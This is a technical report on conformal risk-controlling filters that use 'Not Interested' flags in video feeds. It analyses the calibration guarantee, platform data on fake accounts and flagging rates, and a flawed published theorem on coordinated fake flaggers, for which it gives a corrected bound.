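# Risk-controlling filters when test users differ from calibration users

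## How a filter's threshold is set and what the guarantee promises

A recommender system picks a few items from a very large stock to show a user next, such as videos in a feed or products on a shop's front page. Many platforms give users a way to object, such as YouTube's "Not Interested" button, but users often can't tell what a click changes, and the effect can be small. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) proposed a risk-controlling filter, which ties such clicks to a provable result. Someone sets a tolerable share of unwanted items, and the filter removes items until the average share is at or below that level.

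The filter's guarantee is statistical. The platform sets the filter using users whose clicks it has recorded, then applies it to users whose clicks it has not yet seen. If future users resemble the recorded ones, a short proof shows that the average meets the stated level. The proof no longer applies if the two groups differ, because some recorded accounts were fake or some kinds of people were missing from the records, and the average can then drift away from that level.

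### From a ranking to a filtered feed

Suppose a video feed uses a model called the ranker to score every video by its likely relevance to a given user. A separate model predicts the chance that this user would flag the video by clicking "Not Interested". A flag expresses distaste, unlike a report of a rule violation, which would send the video to removal or review. The video's predicted safety is one minus the predicted chance of a flag.

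The filter removes every video whose predicted safety is below a threshold λ, so a larger λ removes more videos. The user then sees the top k remaining videos in the ranker's order. For example, a video with a 30% predicted chance of a flag has a predicted safety of 0.7, so it is kept when λ is 0.6 and removed when λ is 0.8. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) use this form of filter in *With a Little Help From My Friends* and show each user k = 20 videos.

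The risk of a list is the share of its items that the user flags, so one flag in a list of twenty gives a risk of 0.05. The maximum possible risk, written B, is 1. By convention, the risk of an empty list is usually counted as zero. Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues (2023) do this in *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* by dividing the number of bad items by the length of the list or by one, whichever is larger.

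The nominal risk, α, is the level that the filter is guaranteed not to exceed on average. A group's realised risk is the average risk its users face after deployment. The gap is the realised risk minus the nominal risk. It is positive when the guarantee is not met for that group and negative when the filter is stricter than required. The calibration set consists of the Q held-out users whose flags set the threshold. A test user is anyone the platform then applies the filter to.

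### The calibration rule

The rule for choosing λ comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, who devised it for any bounded loss that shrinks as a filter or a prediction becomes more cautious. Here the loss is the risk of a user's list. Write $L_i(\lambda)$ for the risk that calibration user i would meet at threshold λ. The platform takes the smallest λ that satisfies

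$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+L_2(\lambda)+\dots+L_Q(\lambda)+B}{Q+1}\;\le\;\alpha .$$

The rule chooses the smallest qualifying λ because every increase in λ removes more videos from the feed. The test user's flags are unknown, so the rule adds an extra B to the numerator, as if that user would flag everything, and then averages over Q + 1 people.

With nine calibration users and α = 0.2, the left-hand side is the sum of nine losses plus one, divided by ten, so the losses may sum to at most 1. Suppose they sum to 1.4 at λ = 0.5, to 1.0 at λ = 0.6, the next value on the platform's grid, and to more than 1.4 at any lower value. The rule rejects 0.5, where the left-hand side is 0.24, and picks 0.6, where it is exactly 0.2. Comparing the plain average with α would have allowed 0.5, because 1.4 divided by nine is about 0.16. The rule is stricter because it adds an allowance for the unseen user, which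 has a large effect when there are only nine calibration users.

The example used from here on is larger, and its figures are illustrative. The calibration set has Q = 4,000 users, the average risk without a filter is 0.002, and the platform wants to cut it by a quarter, to α = 0.0015. The number of users and the size of the cut are similar to those in the 2026 experiments of De Toni and colleagues. Each list has twenty videos, so each flag adds 0.05 to the sum of losses. Without a filter, the sum is 8, or 160 flags across the 4,000 lists. A cut of exactly a quarter would leave 120 flags, but the rule allows a sum of only 0.0015 × 4,001 − 1, or almost exactly 5, which is 100 flags. The difference of twenty flags comes from the imaginary test user, who is assumed to flag every video. The 25% cut the platform wanted therefore becomes a 37.5% cut in the calibration data.

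### Why the promise holds

The proof compares the calibrated threshold, $\hat\lambda$, with an oracle threshold, $\lambda^*$, which is the smallest λ at which the average loss of all Q + 1 people, including the test user, is at most α. No platform could compute $\lambda^*$, because it would need to know the test user's flags in advance.

The calibrated threshold is never looser than the oracle threshold. The test user's real loss is at most B, so any λ that passes the rule with B in the numerator also passes with the real loss in its place. In the nine-user case, if the tenth person's loss at λ = 0.5 is 0.6 or less, the ten losses sum to at most 2, their average is at most 0.2, and the oracle threshold is 0.5 or lower. If the tenth loss is above 0.6, the oracle threshold is λ = 0.6. It is never higher, because at λ = 0.6 even a tenth loss of 1 brings the total only to 2.

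Next, suppose that no user's loss rises when $\lambda$ rises. Since $\hat\lambda \ge \lambda^*$, the test user's loss at the calibrated threshold is no larger than at the oracle threshold, so it is enough to bound the oracle's risk.

Exchangeability enters at this point, and nowhere earlier. It is the assumption that calibration and test users could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. Put the loss curves of all Q + 1 people into a bag and forget which curve belongs to whom. The oracle threshold depends only on what is in the bag. Under exchangeability, the test user is equally likely to be any of the people in it, so the test user's expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is simply the average loss in the bag, and the definition of $\lambda^*$ keeps that average at or below α. Averaging over all the bags that could have turned up gives

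$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{Q+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_{Q+1}(\lambda^*)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{Q+1}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{Q+1}L_i(\lambda^*)\Big]\;\le\;\alpha .$$

The theorem also needs two technical conditions. First, every user's loss must be at most α at the largest available λ, which the platform uses if no λ passes the rule. A setting that removes every video meets this condition. Second, the loss curves must be right-continuous, which ensures that the average loss is at most α at the oracle threshold itself, not only at values just above it. Strictly speaking, a filter that keeps a video whose predicted safety exactly equals λ violates this condition, because the loss drops just after λ rather than at it. Choosing λ from a finite grid, as in the nine-user case, removes the problem.

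*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also argues that the oracle controls the risk and that the calibrated threshold is at least as strict. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, divides the argument differently, into stability and exchangeability, which together give the guarantee. Stability means that leaving the test user out of the threshold calculation does not raise the average loss, and it holds when losses fall as λ rises. This division is useful because the assumptions of falling losses and exchangeability can fail separately. Losses that sometimes rise with λ undermine the comparison between the two thresholds, even if the users are exchangeable. If the promise is meant for honest users only, fake accounts in the calibration set undermine the argument about the bag, because the bag then contains users whom the test user could not have been.

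Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, and randomly splitting one pool of users into calibration and test users satisfies it. The proof does not depend on the quality of the two models. The theorem would still hold for a flag predictor that guessed at random, as long as the losses fell with λ, but the filter would be less useful because it would have to remove a great many harmless videos to get rid of the flagged ones.

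### An average over users and over calibration sets

The expectation in the theorem averages over all Q + 1 people, including both which users are in the calibration set and who the test user is. The risk for a particular calibration set or test user can differ greatly from this average.

In a list of twenty videos, a user's risk is either zero or at least 0.05, which is more than thirty times the α of 0.0015. An average risk of 0.0015 means about three flagged videos per hundred lists, and the guarantee would still hold if all three went to the same user.

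The guarantee doesn't protect individual groups of users either. If half of the users face a realised risk of 0.003 and the other half face none, the average is 0.0015, which is exactly α. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that one global threshold treats light and heavy flaggers differently, and they suggest calibrating on a single user's data where there is enough of it. This matters a good deal for fake accounts, because the theorem covers the average over everyone who could have been sampled, and honest users are only one group among them.

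The guarantee also limits only the average risk over repeated draws of the calibration set. Once a platform has drawn its 4,000 users and fixed the threshold, the risk at that threshold may be somewhat above or below α.

### Gaps that need no shift

Some of the gap that a platform measures after deployment would exist even if test users perfectly resembled calibration users. An auditor who doesn't separate the three causes of this part from the effects of a mismatch will blame fake accounts for a gap that the calibration rule produces by itself.

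**Slack.** The allowance for the unseen user makes the filter a little too strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved in 2022 that the expected risk is at least α − 2B/(Q + 1). They also constructed cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit, so the factor of two cannot be improved in general. In the running example the slack is at most 2/4,001, or about 0.0005, which is a third of the α of 0.0015. An expected risk anywhere between 0.0010 and 0.0015 is therefore consistent with a rule that works as designed. Half of this maximum slack comes from the added B. The other half covers the jump that one user's loss can make at the threshold. For lists of twenty that jump is usually small, so an expected risk of about 0.00125 is more likely. In the nine-user case the slack can be as large as 0.2, the same as α, so the lower limit is zero and uninformative.

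The limit on slack has conditions that the main guarantee does not. Users must be independent draws from one distribution, losses must not be negative, and for any λ fixed in advance, the probability that a user's loss jumps at exactly that λ must be zero. Coarse scores violate the last condition. If the flag predictor rounds to one decimal, thousands of lists change at the same threshold, and the average risk can drop from well above α to far below it in a single step. A coarse grid of candidate thresholds has a similar effect because, as Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) point out in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, the best threshold on the grid is always at least as strict as the best one on the continuous scale. The limit also assumes that some filtering is needed to bring the risk down to α. Where the unfiltered risk is already far below α, the filter lets everything through,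 and the negative gap can be much larger than 2B/(Q + 1).

The 2022 experiments give a sense of how much the risk depends on the chance draw of calibration data. For each of four tasks, the researchers randomly split their data into a calibration set and a test set 1,000 times, and recorded the risk on the test set each time.

| Task | Calibration points | α | Mean risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
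| Outlining gut polyps in medical images | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Labelling objects in photographs | 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Answering open questions | 2,500 | 0.3 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |
| Classifying images in a hierarchy | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |

The means are just below α, as expected from the theorem and the small slack, but many individual splits must have ended above it. Part of the spread comes from sampling error in the test half, which held only 1,000 images in the photograph task, so the table overstates how much the realised risk varies.

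For the feed, the rule leaves 100 flags in the calibration data. If flags fall independently, a count of 100 has a standard deviation of about 10, so the realised risk at the chosen threshold will typically be within roughly 10% of 0.00125. A realised risk above 0.0015 would require a calibration set with unusually few flags, about two standard deviations below the expected number, which would happen in a few per cent of draws. The slack therefore happens to give some protection here. This estimate is optimistic if a handful of users produce most of the flags, because the result then depends heavily on whether those users are in the calibration set.

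The 2023 filter by Angelopoulos and colleagues offers a platform a guarantee about its own calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, it keeps the share of poor items below α. In its simplest form, the filter adds a safety margin of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2Q)}$ to the calibration average and compares the sum with α. With Q = 4,000 users and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.017, eleven times the running example's α of 0.0015, so even a calibration set with no flags would fail. Q would have to exceed half a million for the margin alone to fall below α. The method also works with tighter margins, which it would certainly need for events as rare as flags.

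**Losses that rise with λ.** The proof needs each user's loss to fall or stay level as the filter tightens. A risk defined as a share can break this condition, because removing items can raise it. If a user flags one video in a list of five, the risk is 1/5. If the filter then removes one of the four unflagged videos without replacing it, the risk rises to 1/4. This example contradicts De Toni and colleagues' claim that removing items cannot raise the risk of a list, which they use to argue that the feed filter meets the condition.

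This happens whenever the flag predictor rates a harmless video as less safe than the flagged one. In the worst case, the flagged video has the highest predicted safety of the five. As λ rises, the filter removes the four unflagged videos first, and the risk rises from 1/5 to 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and then 1, before falling to zero when the flagged video is removed. Refilling the list from further down the ranking doesn't solve the problem, because the user may flag the new video too, which raises the risk from 1/5 to 2/5. The 2025 paper also proposes replacing removed videos with ones the user has already seen and not flagged, which is meant to avoid both problems.

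If a loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter, the expected risk can in theory come arbitrarily close to the maximum, B. The 2022 paper constructs losses for which this happens, even though the rule is meant to keep the expected risk at or below α. Aldirawi, Li and Guo explain the mechanism with a simple version. Suppose every threshold on a long grid except the last has the same true risk p, well above α, and each user's loss at each of those thresholds is an independent coin toss. The calibration average at any one of those thresholds will probably be too high to pass, as it should be. But with enough thresholds, one of them will pass by luck, and the rule stops at the first that does. Falling losses prevent this because a threshold can then pass only if all the stricter ones do too.

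Real feeds are far from this construction. Most lists contain no flagged videos, so their risk stays at zero whatever the filter removes. In a list of twenty with one flagged video, removing a harmless one raises the risk only from 1/20 to 1/19. The effect is therefore probably small in practice for a decent predictor, but the theorem is not proved until the flaw is fixed.

The remedy is to replace each loss by its maximum over all stricter thresholds:

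$$\tilde L_i(\lambda)=\max_{\lambda'\ge\lambda}L_i(\lambda').$$

The new loss cannot increase as λ increases, so the theorem applies to it. It is also never smaller than the real loss, so the guarantee holds for the real loss too. Both the 2022 paper and a footnote in the feed paper describe this method, although the footnote mentions only the order of the items as a reason one might need it.

How much the adjustment raises the loss depends on how good the flag predictor is. Suppose a user flags one video in a list of twenty and nothing refills the list. If the predictor ranks that video as the least safe, the filter removes it first and the adjusted loss is still 1/20. If it ranks third safest, the adjusted loss is 1/3, because it will at some point be one of three videos left. If it ranks safest, the adjusted loss is 1, and five such users would use up the whole allowance of 5 in the running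 example. With a predictor no better than chance, the adjusted loss of a list with one flag averages 0.18 instead of 0.05. If each of the 160 flags falls in a different list, the unfiltered sum rises from 8 to about 29, and the filter will have to remove a large part of the feed to bring it down to 5.

The remedy also has a drawback outside recommendation. Aldirawi and colleagues tested it on object detection in photographs, using 2,500 calibration images, α = 0.33 and a loss that combined missed objects with a penalty for too many detections. Under the ordinary rule, the test risk averaged close to α and exceeded it in about 48% of 3,000 random splits, which is consistent with a guarantee that covers only the average risk. Using the maximum reduced that share to about 2%, but raised the mean number of detections per image from 5.1 to 12.6. Their own alternative keeps the original loss and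 lowers α by roughly $B\sqrt{\log(2m)/(2Q)}$, where m is the number of candidate thresholds. With this correction, the mean was 8.7 detections per image and the risk exceeded α in about 1% of splits, although they had not established that these data meet the condition for the method's exact guarantee.

That alternative works better for an α of 0.33 than for one of 0.0015. With 4,000 users and a grid of 100 thresholds, the full correction is about 0.028, nineteen times the nominal risk in the running example. Subtracting it from that risk leaves a negative target, which no filter can meet. Angelopoulos's stability bounds for non-monotone losses do not obviously help either. His sharpest general result requires a loss that changes continuously with the threshold, but the flagged share of a short list changes in steps.

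## Observations of platforms: fake accounts and flagging habits

In practice, a calibration set of Q users is a sample of Q accounts from a platform's logs. De Toni and colleagues argued in 2026 that the platform must draw this sample from all its users, because leaving accounts out could create a mismatch with the users it later serves. The sample will then include fake accounts roughly in proportion to their activity, along with real people who flag often and others who never flag. Platforms publish estimates of how many of their users are fake, but hardly any data on how individual users flag.

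### The share of fake accounts

In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, Meta estimates that "violating" accounts made up less than 5% of the people who used Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp each day in the last quarter of 2025. These are accounts that Meta believes exist to break its terms of service, such as bots and spam accounts. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) put fake accounts on Facebook alone at about 4% of daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. At 5%, the 4,000 calibration users in the running example would include about 200 fakes.

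Meta's company-wide estimate of fake accounts relies on the judgement of reviewers, who check a limited sample of accounts for profile details and behaviour that seem inauthentic. They see less of what happens on WhatsApp because it is encrypted. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta added new signals to its method and began concentrating on recent activity. It believes these changes explain the rise from its previous estimate, so the rise is poor evidence that fake accounts became more common. Meta also warns that the true number may differ significantly from its estimate.

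The share of fakes in a calibration set may be higher than these percentages, because Meta counts people and a platform's logs record accounts. Meta tries to merge all the accounts that belong to one person, and it excludes people from the violating total if they also have an active legitimate account. Someone with one legitimate account and ten fake ones therefore adds nothing to the 5%, yet all eleven accounts could end up in the calibration set. This could matter a lot on platforms with lax rules, where one user can open dozens of accounts, according to research cited by De Toni and colleagues.

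Meta's definition of a fake account is also broader than the one that matters for calibration. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, fake accounts include personal profiles that represent a business or a pet. The owner of such a profile may flag videos sincerely, and those flags would then be as useful as anyone else's.

Social Media Today reported that many people question Meta's 4% estimate because of the fake profiles they have come across themselves. Those encounters are weak evidence of how common fake accounts are, since one spam account can contact thousands of people. The outlet also applied the percentage to Facebook's more than 3 billion monthly users, but Meta's estimate is a share of daily users.

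### Why removal counts don't measure prevalence

Platforms also publish the number of fake accounts they remove. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. The quarterly figure had been as high as 1.4 billion a year earlier and as low as 687 million in the second quarter of 2025.

TikTok's counts have varied just as much. The company removed 77.0 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2025, according to HapaKenya's *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement* (2025), and 118.6 million in the third, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026) reported 147.7 million for the fourth quarter. Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok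 removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan during Q1 2026* reported a drop to 86.3 million in the first quarter of 2026.

A removal count measures how many fakes a platform takes down over a period, while prevalence measures how many are active at a given time. Prevalence depends on how long fakes survive as well as how many are removed. Facebook's 1.1 billion removals in a quarter come to about 12 million a day. At that rate, about 83,000 fakes would exist at any moment if each lasted ten minutes, and about 360 million if each lasted thirty days. Meta says that it often detects fake accounts within minutes of their creation, so a large share of the removed accounts probably never had time to build up a viewing history and would hardly ever appear in calibration data. The fakes that matter for the filter are the ones that survive for weeks, and they may be a small part of the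 removal count.

The number of removals can also change when prevalence does not. Meta leaves blocked sign-ups out of its figures, so if it blocked more fakes at sign-up, removals would fall even if the same number of fakes remained on the platform. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, Facebook's removals rose by 59%, from 692 million to 1.1 billion, while the estimated share of fakes rose by one percentage point.

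Comparing removals with the number of people in the world is even less informative. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* reports that VAB, an advertising trade body, equated the 2025 total with 43% of the world's population. The 2024 total was 4.33 billion, more than the number of people who use Facebook in a month.

None of these figures shows how fake accounts flag videos. TikTok (2025) reported changes in its removals of fake followers and fake likes, which people use to make an account or video look popular, but the published counts do not cover fake "Not Interested" clicks. Meta says many fake accounts belong to spam campaigns run for money, and a spammer has little reason to flag videos in a feed. The typical fake account in a calibration set may therefore never flag anything.

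Networks with a political purpose might have more reason to flag, but the ones Meta finds are small. In the first half of 2026 it disrupted six, which had about 1,450 Facebook accounts in total. A random sample of 4,000 from 3 billion users has about a 1 in 500 chance of including any of these accounts. Networks of that size would matter only if the platform calibrated separately for a small country or language group, or if many more such accounts went undetected.

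### Missed fakes and wrongly removed people

Meta told the UK committee that its automated systems found 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted on in the last quarter of 2025 before any user reported them. This figure leaves out the fakes that nobody found, so it is not a detection rate. Suppose a platform has 10,000 fake accounts and removes 1,000 of them, 999 through its own systems and one after a user's report. It can truthfully report a rate of 99.9% even though 9,000 fakes are still active. The prevalence estimate tries to include undetected fakes, but it also misses those that look genuine to the reviewers.

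There is a little more evidence on mistakes in the other direction. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the precision of its enforcement averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The measure covers enforcement in general, and the error rate for fake accounts could be much higher or lower. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a far smaller figure, less than 0.1% of content wrongly removed, but this is a share of everything people posted, most of which nobody would have considered removing. It also says that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful actions in late 2025.

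TikTok reinstated 8.8 million of the 184 million videos it removed in the first quarter of 2026, or 4.8%, according to B360 Nepal's *TikTok releases Q1 2026 community guidelines enforcement report*. This figure again covers videos, not accounts, and includes only the mistakes that a further review corrected. Outside scrutiny of account removals is just beginning. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, will examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts. A platform that deletes suspected fakes before calibration will thus lose some honest users and keep some fakes, and the effect on the guarantee depends on how each group flags.

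Real people who flag for money are harder to identify than automated accounts. Meta links accounts to a single owner through signals such as shared devices, IP addresses and similar user names. These signals won't connect hired people who each have their own phone and an ordinary viewing history, apart from the paid clicks. A fake review might repeat the wording of others, but a "Not Interested" click contains no text to compare. De Toni and colleagues point out that the participants need only share a target and an action. They don't have to act at the same moment or know anything about each other.

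The same researchers cite a price of $0.80 to $3.00 for 100 real people to interact with a chosen profile. A small campaign is therefore almost free, but it would rarely show up in a random calibration sample. To make up 1% of the sample, the hired people would have to be about 1% of the users the platform samples from. On Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with over 300 million daily users, that is 3 million people. One action from each would cost between $24,000 and $90,000 at the quoted prices, if a buyer could find that many people, and repeated flagging would presumably cost more. Calibrating on a smaller population would make the campaign proportionally cheaper.

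### How often people flag

The best public evidence on flagging comes from KuaiRand, a dataset of Kuaishou users' activity between 8 April and 8 May 2022. About 29% of the 27,000 sampled users gave negative feedback on at least one video during the month, and De Toni and colleagues (2025) kept only those users in their analysis. Further filtering left 7,601 users, who watched a mean of 7,417 videos each (median 4,623). The feedback includes clicks on "Do not recommend" and "Report", so some of it may be complaints about rule violations.

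| Share of watched videos that the user flagged | Users | Percentage of users |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 4,569 | 60.1% |
| 0.1% to under 0.3% | 1,909 | 25.1% |
| 0.3% to under 1% | 827 | 10.9% |
| 1% or more | 296 | 3.9% |

These rates imply an average of at least 0.09% per user. The 2026 paper gives the average rate on Kuaishou as 0.002%, which is too low even if the silent 71% are included. An appendix to that paper puts the rate for two groups of videos at about 0.002, or 0.2%, so the percent sign in "0.002%" is probably a mistake. The running example's unfiltered risk of 0.002 is based on the appendix's figure.

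Because flags are so rare, a few people strongly influence the threshold. The 3.9% of users in the last row account for at least 13% of the sum of all 7,601 users' flagging rates, and probably much more. That minimum assumes that each of them flags exactly 1% of videos and that everyone else is at the top of their range. In the running example, a user who flags 1% of videos adds 0.01 to the sum of losses on average, five times as much as the average user. Someone who flags every video in a list of twenty adds 1, as much as 500 average users. If most people flagged a tenth of what they saw, the same user would add only as much as ten of them.

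A platform that kept its silent users would be even more exposed. Suppose the average risk of 0.002 applies only to the 29% who flag. The average over all users is then 0.00058, and a 25% cut gives an α of 0.000435. With 4,000 calibration users, there would be about 46 flags before filtering, but the rule would allow a sum of losses of only 0.74, or 14 flags. The intended 25% cut would become about 70%. A single account that flagged its whole list would exceed the limit. The platform could offset much of this by calibrating on more users, since the allowance for the unseen user shrinks as Q grows.

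De Toni and colleagues note that a small group of people who flag often and in good faith can push the filter towards stricter settings for everyone, much as a coordinated group can.

### What a flag means, and what silence means

The filter treats all flags alike, but people click "Not Interested" for different reasons. De Toni and colleagues draw on two studies of unwanted recommendations, one by Hong and colleagues (2025) on why people use the button and one by Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) on YouTube. People may object to a video because it conflicts with their values, upsets them, or is mediocre and wastes their time. Some click because they are tired of seeing similar videos. Judgements of harm also vary between cultures, so two groups shown the same feed could produce quite different risks.

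Hong and colleagues also found that users often expect a click to reduce similar content in their own feed without penalising the video or its creator. Under a shared threshold, however, someone who flags a fifth cooking video in a row out of boredom also affects how much the platform removes from other people's feeds.

Flagging out of boredom is a further problem because it depends on what the platform has recently shown. If the filter fills gaps with videos the user has already seen, some users may flag the repeats, and the extra flags would lead to a stricter threshold at the next calibration and then to more repeats. De Toni and colleagues raise this loop as a possibility but have not tested it on live users. If it occurs, exchangeability fails even without fake accounts, because the calibration users were responding to a different feed from the one the test users will see.

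Users who don't flag a video may still not want it. The 2025 paper cites evidence that few YouTube users know about the "Not Interested" button, and the equivalent on Kuaishou takes several taps to reach. Many people probably just swipe to the next video. In KuaiRand, 21% of views involved no watch time. Nearly 9% of the users flagged a video on a second viewing but not on the first. They watched these videos for an average of half a second the first time and almost eleven seconds the second, which suggests that many had skipped the video before forming an opinion. Recorded risk therefore probably understates how much of a feed people don't want, and a guarantee about flags covers only the objections that people register.

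Watch time can't easily replace the missing flags. Flagged and unflagged videos had similar distributions of watch time, with many views near zero and another peak around the full length of the video.

### Legal duties and missing data

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services. Under Article 34(2), platforms must consider how intentional manipulation of their service, including inauthentic use or automated activity, affects those risks. The article does not set a maximum share of fake accounts or prescribe a test for recommendation filters. De Toni and colleagues argue that platforms should study coordinated flagging as part of their assessment before widely deploying a risk-controlling filter, and they present their 2026 paper as an audit of this kind.

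No platform is publicly known to run a conformal filter based on "Not Interested" flags, so the evidence on how such a filter would handle fake accounts in practice comes from proofs and simulations. No known public dataset identifies both users' flags and fake accounts. As far as De Toni and colleagues know, KuaiRand is the only public dataset with realistic "Not Interested" feedback. Mozilla's YouTube Regrets dataset contains negative feedback only in aggregate, without individual user profiles. To study manipulation, the researchers picked KuaiRand users at random and simulated hostile flagging by them.

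Researchers who study other kinds of manipulation have also had to invent their fake accounts. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) added simulated accounts that worked together to promote chosen items to public datasets of news clicks, film ratings and music listening. In one test on film ratings, the promoted items gained almost no extra exposure until the injected accounts reached about 20 to 25%. That threshold can't be applied to flags, because flags are far scarcer than ratings and push a filter in the opposite direction. An outsider can therefore estimate very roughly how many of a real platform's calibration accounts are fake, but has no measurement of whether those accounts flag more or less than honest users, or never flag at all.

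## Proofs about mixed populations: why all accounts are used and what fake ones change

In their 2026 paper, De Toni and colleagues advise a platform against leaving out suspected fake accounts when it sets the filter's threshold, because the remaining accounts could differ from the users it later serves.

Their argument depends on the exchangeability step of the proof. Suppose a platform calibrated only on accounts more than a year old and then filtered everyone's feed. A newcomer could not have been one of the calibration users, so the newcomer's expected risk need not equal the average loss in the bag. In 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues bounded how far the risk can drift in such cases and showed that reweighting the calibration users can restore the guarantee if the platform knows how the two groups differ.

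Calibrating on a random sample of all accounts avoids the mismatch, and the guarantee then holds for a randomly chosen account, which may be fake. Only honest users need protection from unwanted videos, and their average risk can be above or below α even when the average over all accounts is α.

### The 2026 theorem

De Toni and colleagues' Theorem 1 is about this narrower promise. It covers K users in the calibration set who flag strategically, through the ordinary "Not Interested" button, and whose average risk at the chosen threshold is $r_F$. The theorem states that an honest test user's expected risk is at most

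$$\max\Big\{0,\;\alpha-\frac{K\,r_F}{Q+1}\Big\}.$$

The calibration rule limits the total losses across all calibration accounts, so any losses from fake accounts reduce the amount allowed for honest users.

In the running example, the losses may sum to at most 5, which is equivalent to 100 flags. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 accounts are fake, and each still flags two of its twenty videos at the chosen threshold. Their average risk is 0.1, so their losses sum to 4 and use up 80 of the 100 flags. That leaves only 20 flags for the 3,960 honest users, who would produce about 158 without a filter. By the theorem, the honest users' expected risk is no more than about 0.0005, which is a 75% cut, although the platform asked for only 25%.

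A corollary covers accounts that flag everything they see, so $r_F$ is 1. Five such accounts would use up the limit in the running example, and the filter would have to tighten until no honest calibration user flagged anything. With six, no threshold would pass until some of these accounts ran out of videos to flag. De Toni and colleagues assume a platform would probably detect and remove users who flag far too much, and their simulated attackers never flag more than 10% of their videos.

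The researchers conclude that hostile coordination "can only strengthen" the guarantee, although their simulations show that it can make honest users' recommendations much worse. The conclusion holds for the 40 accounts above but not for every group of fake accounts, and the theorem itself is false when the fake accounts flag little or nothing.

### The error in the proof

The proof in the paper's appendix starts from the calibration rule and moves the fake accounts' losses to the other side. This step is correct, and it gives

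$$\sum_{\text{honest } i} L_i(\hat\lambda)+B\;\le\;(Q+1)\,\alpha-K\,r_F .$$

The proof then divides both sides by Q + 1 and applies the 2022 guarantee, as if the sum on the left-hand side came from Q honest calibration users, but only Q − K honest users contributed to it. Dividing by Q + 1 has the same effect as adding K honest users who never flag, which makes the honest average look smaller than it is.

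The nine-user case from earlier, with α = 0.2, is a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose six of the nine calibration accounts are fake and never flag. At each threshold, the three honest users and the honest test user have the same loss, which is 1/3 at λ = 0.5. The nine calibration losses then sum to 1, the most the rule allows, so λ = 0.5 passes and the test user's risk is 1/3. Since $r_F$ is zero, the theorem would bound that risk by 0.2.

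The proof also treats $r_F$ as a fixed number, but the fake accounts' risk changes with the threshold. If the filter removes the videos those accounts flagged, their risk falls. De Toni and colleagues discuss this effect after the theorem, and a correct proof has to allow for it.

### A corrected bound for honest users

The bound below is original to this report, but its proof closely follows the 2022 proof. It assumes that, given the fake accounts' loss curves, the honest calibration users and the honest test user are exchangeable. The fake accounts can follow any plan that doesn't treat the honest calibration users differently from the honest test user. They may even have influenced the flag predictor's training, because a badly trained predictor affects honest calibration and test users alike.

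The proof again compares the calibrated threshold $\hat\lambda$ with an oracle threshold $\lambda^*$, now defined as the smallest λ at which the losses of the fake accounts, the honest calibration users and the test user sum to at most (Q + 1)α. The calibrated threshold is at least as strict as the oracle threshold for the same reason as in the 2022 proof, so the test user's risk is no larger at $\hat\lambda$ than at $\lambda^*$.

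Now put only the Q − K + 1 honest people into the bag. The oracle threshold doesn't depend on which of them is the test user, so that person's expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is the average loss in this smaller bag. The honest losses sum to at most (Q + 1)α minus the fake accounts' losses, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{honest}}(\hat\lambda)\big]\;\le\;\frac{(Q+1)\,\alpha-K\,r_F}{Q+1-K}\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha-\beta\,r_F}{1-\beta},$$

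where β is the fake share K/Q and $r_F$ is the fake accounts' risk at $\hat\lambda$, averaged over calibration sets. Using the risk at $\hat\lambda$ is safe because the fake accounts' losses also fall as λ rises. Their losses at the looser threshold $\lambda^*$ are at least as large, so they leave no more room for honest users than the formula allows.

For the 40 accounts with a risk of 0.1, the corrected bound is 0.000505 and the published one is 0.000500, so the mistake hardly matters. In the nine-user counterexample, the corrected bound is 2/4, or 0.5, which is above the test user's risk of 0.33.

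Earlier work on conformal prediction supports the correction. That method is the special case in which the loss is 1 when a set of predicted answers misses the true one, and 0 otherwise. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, studied calibration data in which a small share of points comes from a different distribution. They showed that the usual guarantee still holds for test points from the same mixture, but not for clean test points alone. In the notation used here, their bound for clean points is

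$$r_H\;\le\;\alpha+\beta\,(r_H-r_F),$$

where $r_H$ is the risk for clean points. Solving it for $r_H$ gives the approximate form of the corrected bound.

### When flagging strengthens the promise

The corrected bound is below α exactly when $r_F$ is above α. With lists of twenty videos and an α of 0.0015, this happens when there are more than three surviving flags per hundred fake accounts, so two flags among the 40 accounts would be enough. Almost any campaign that flags videos the filter hasn't already removed will therefore make the filter stricter for honest users.

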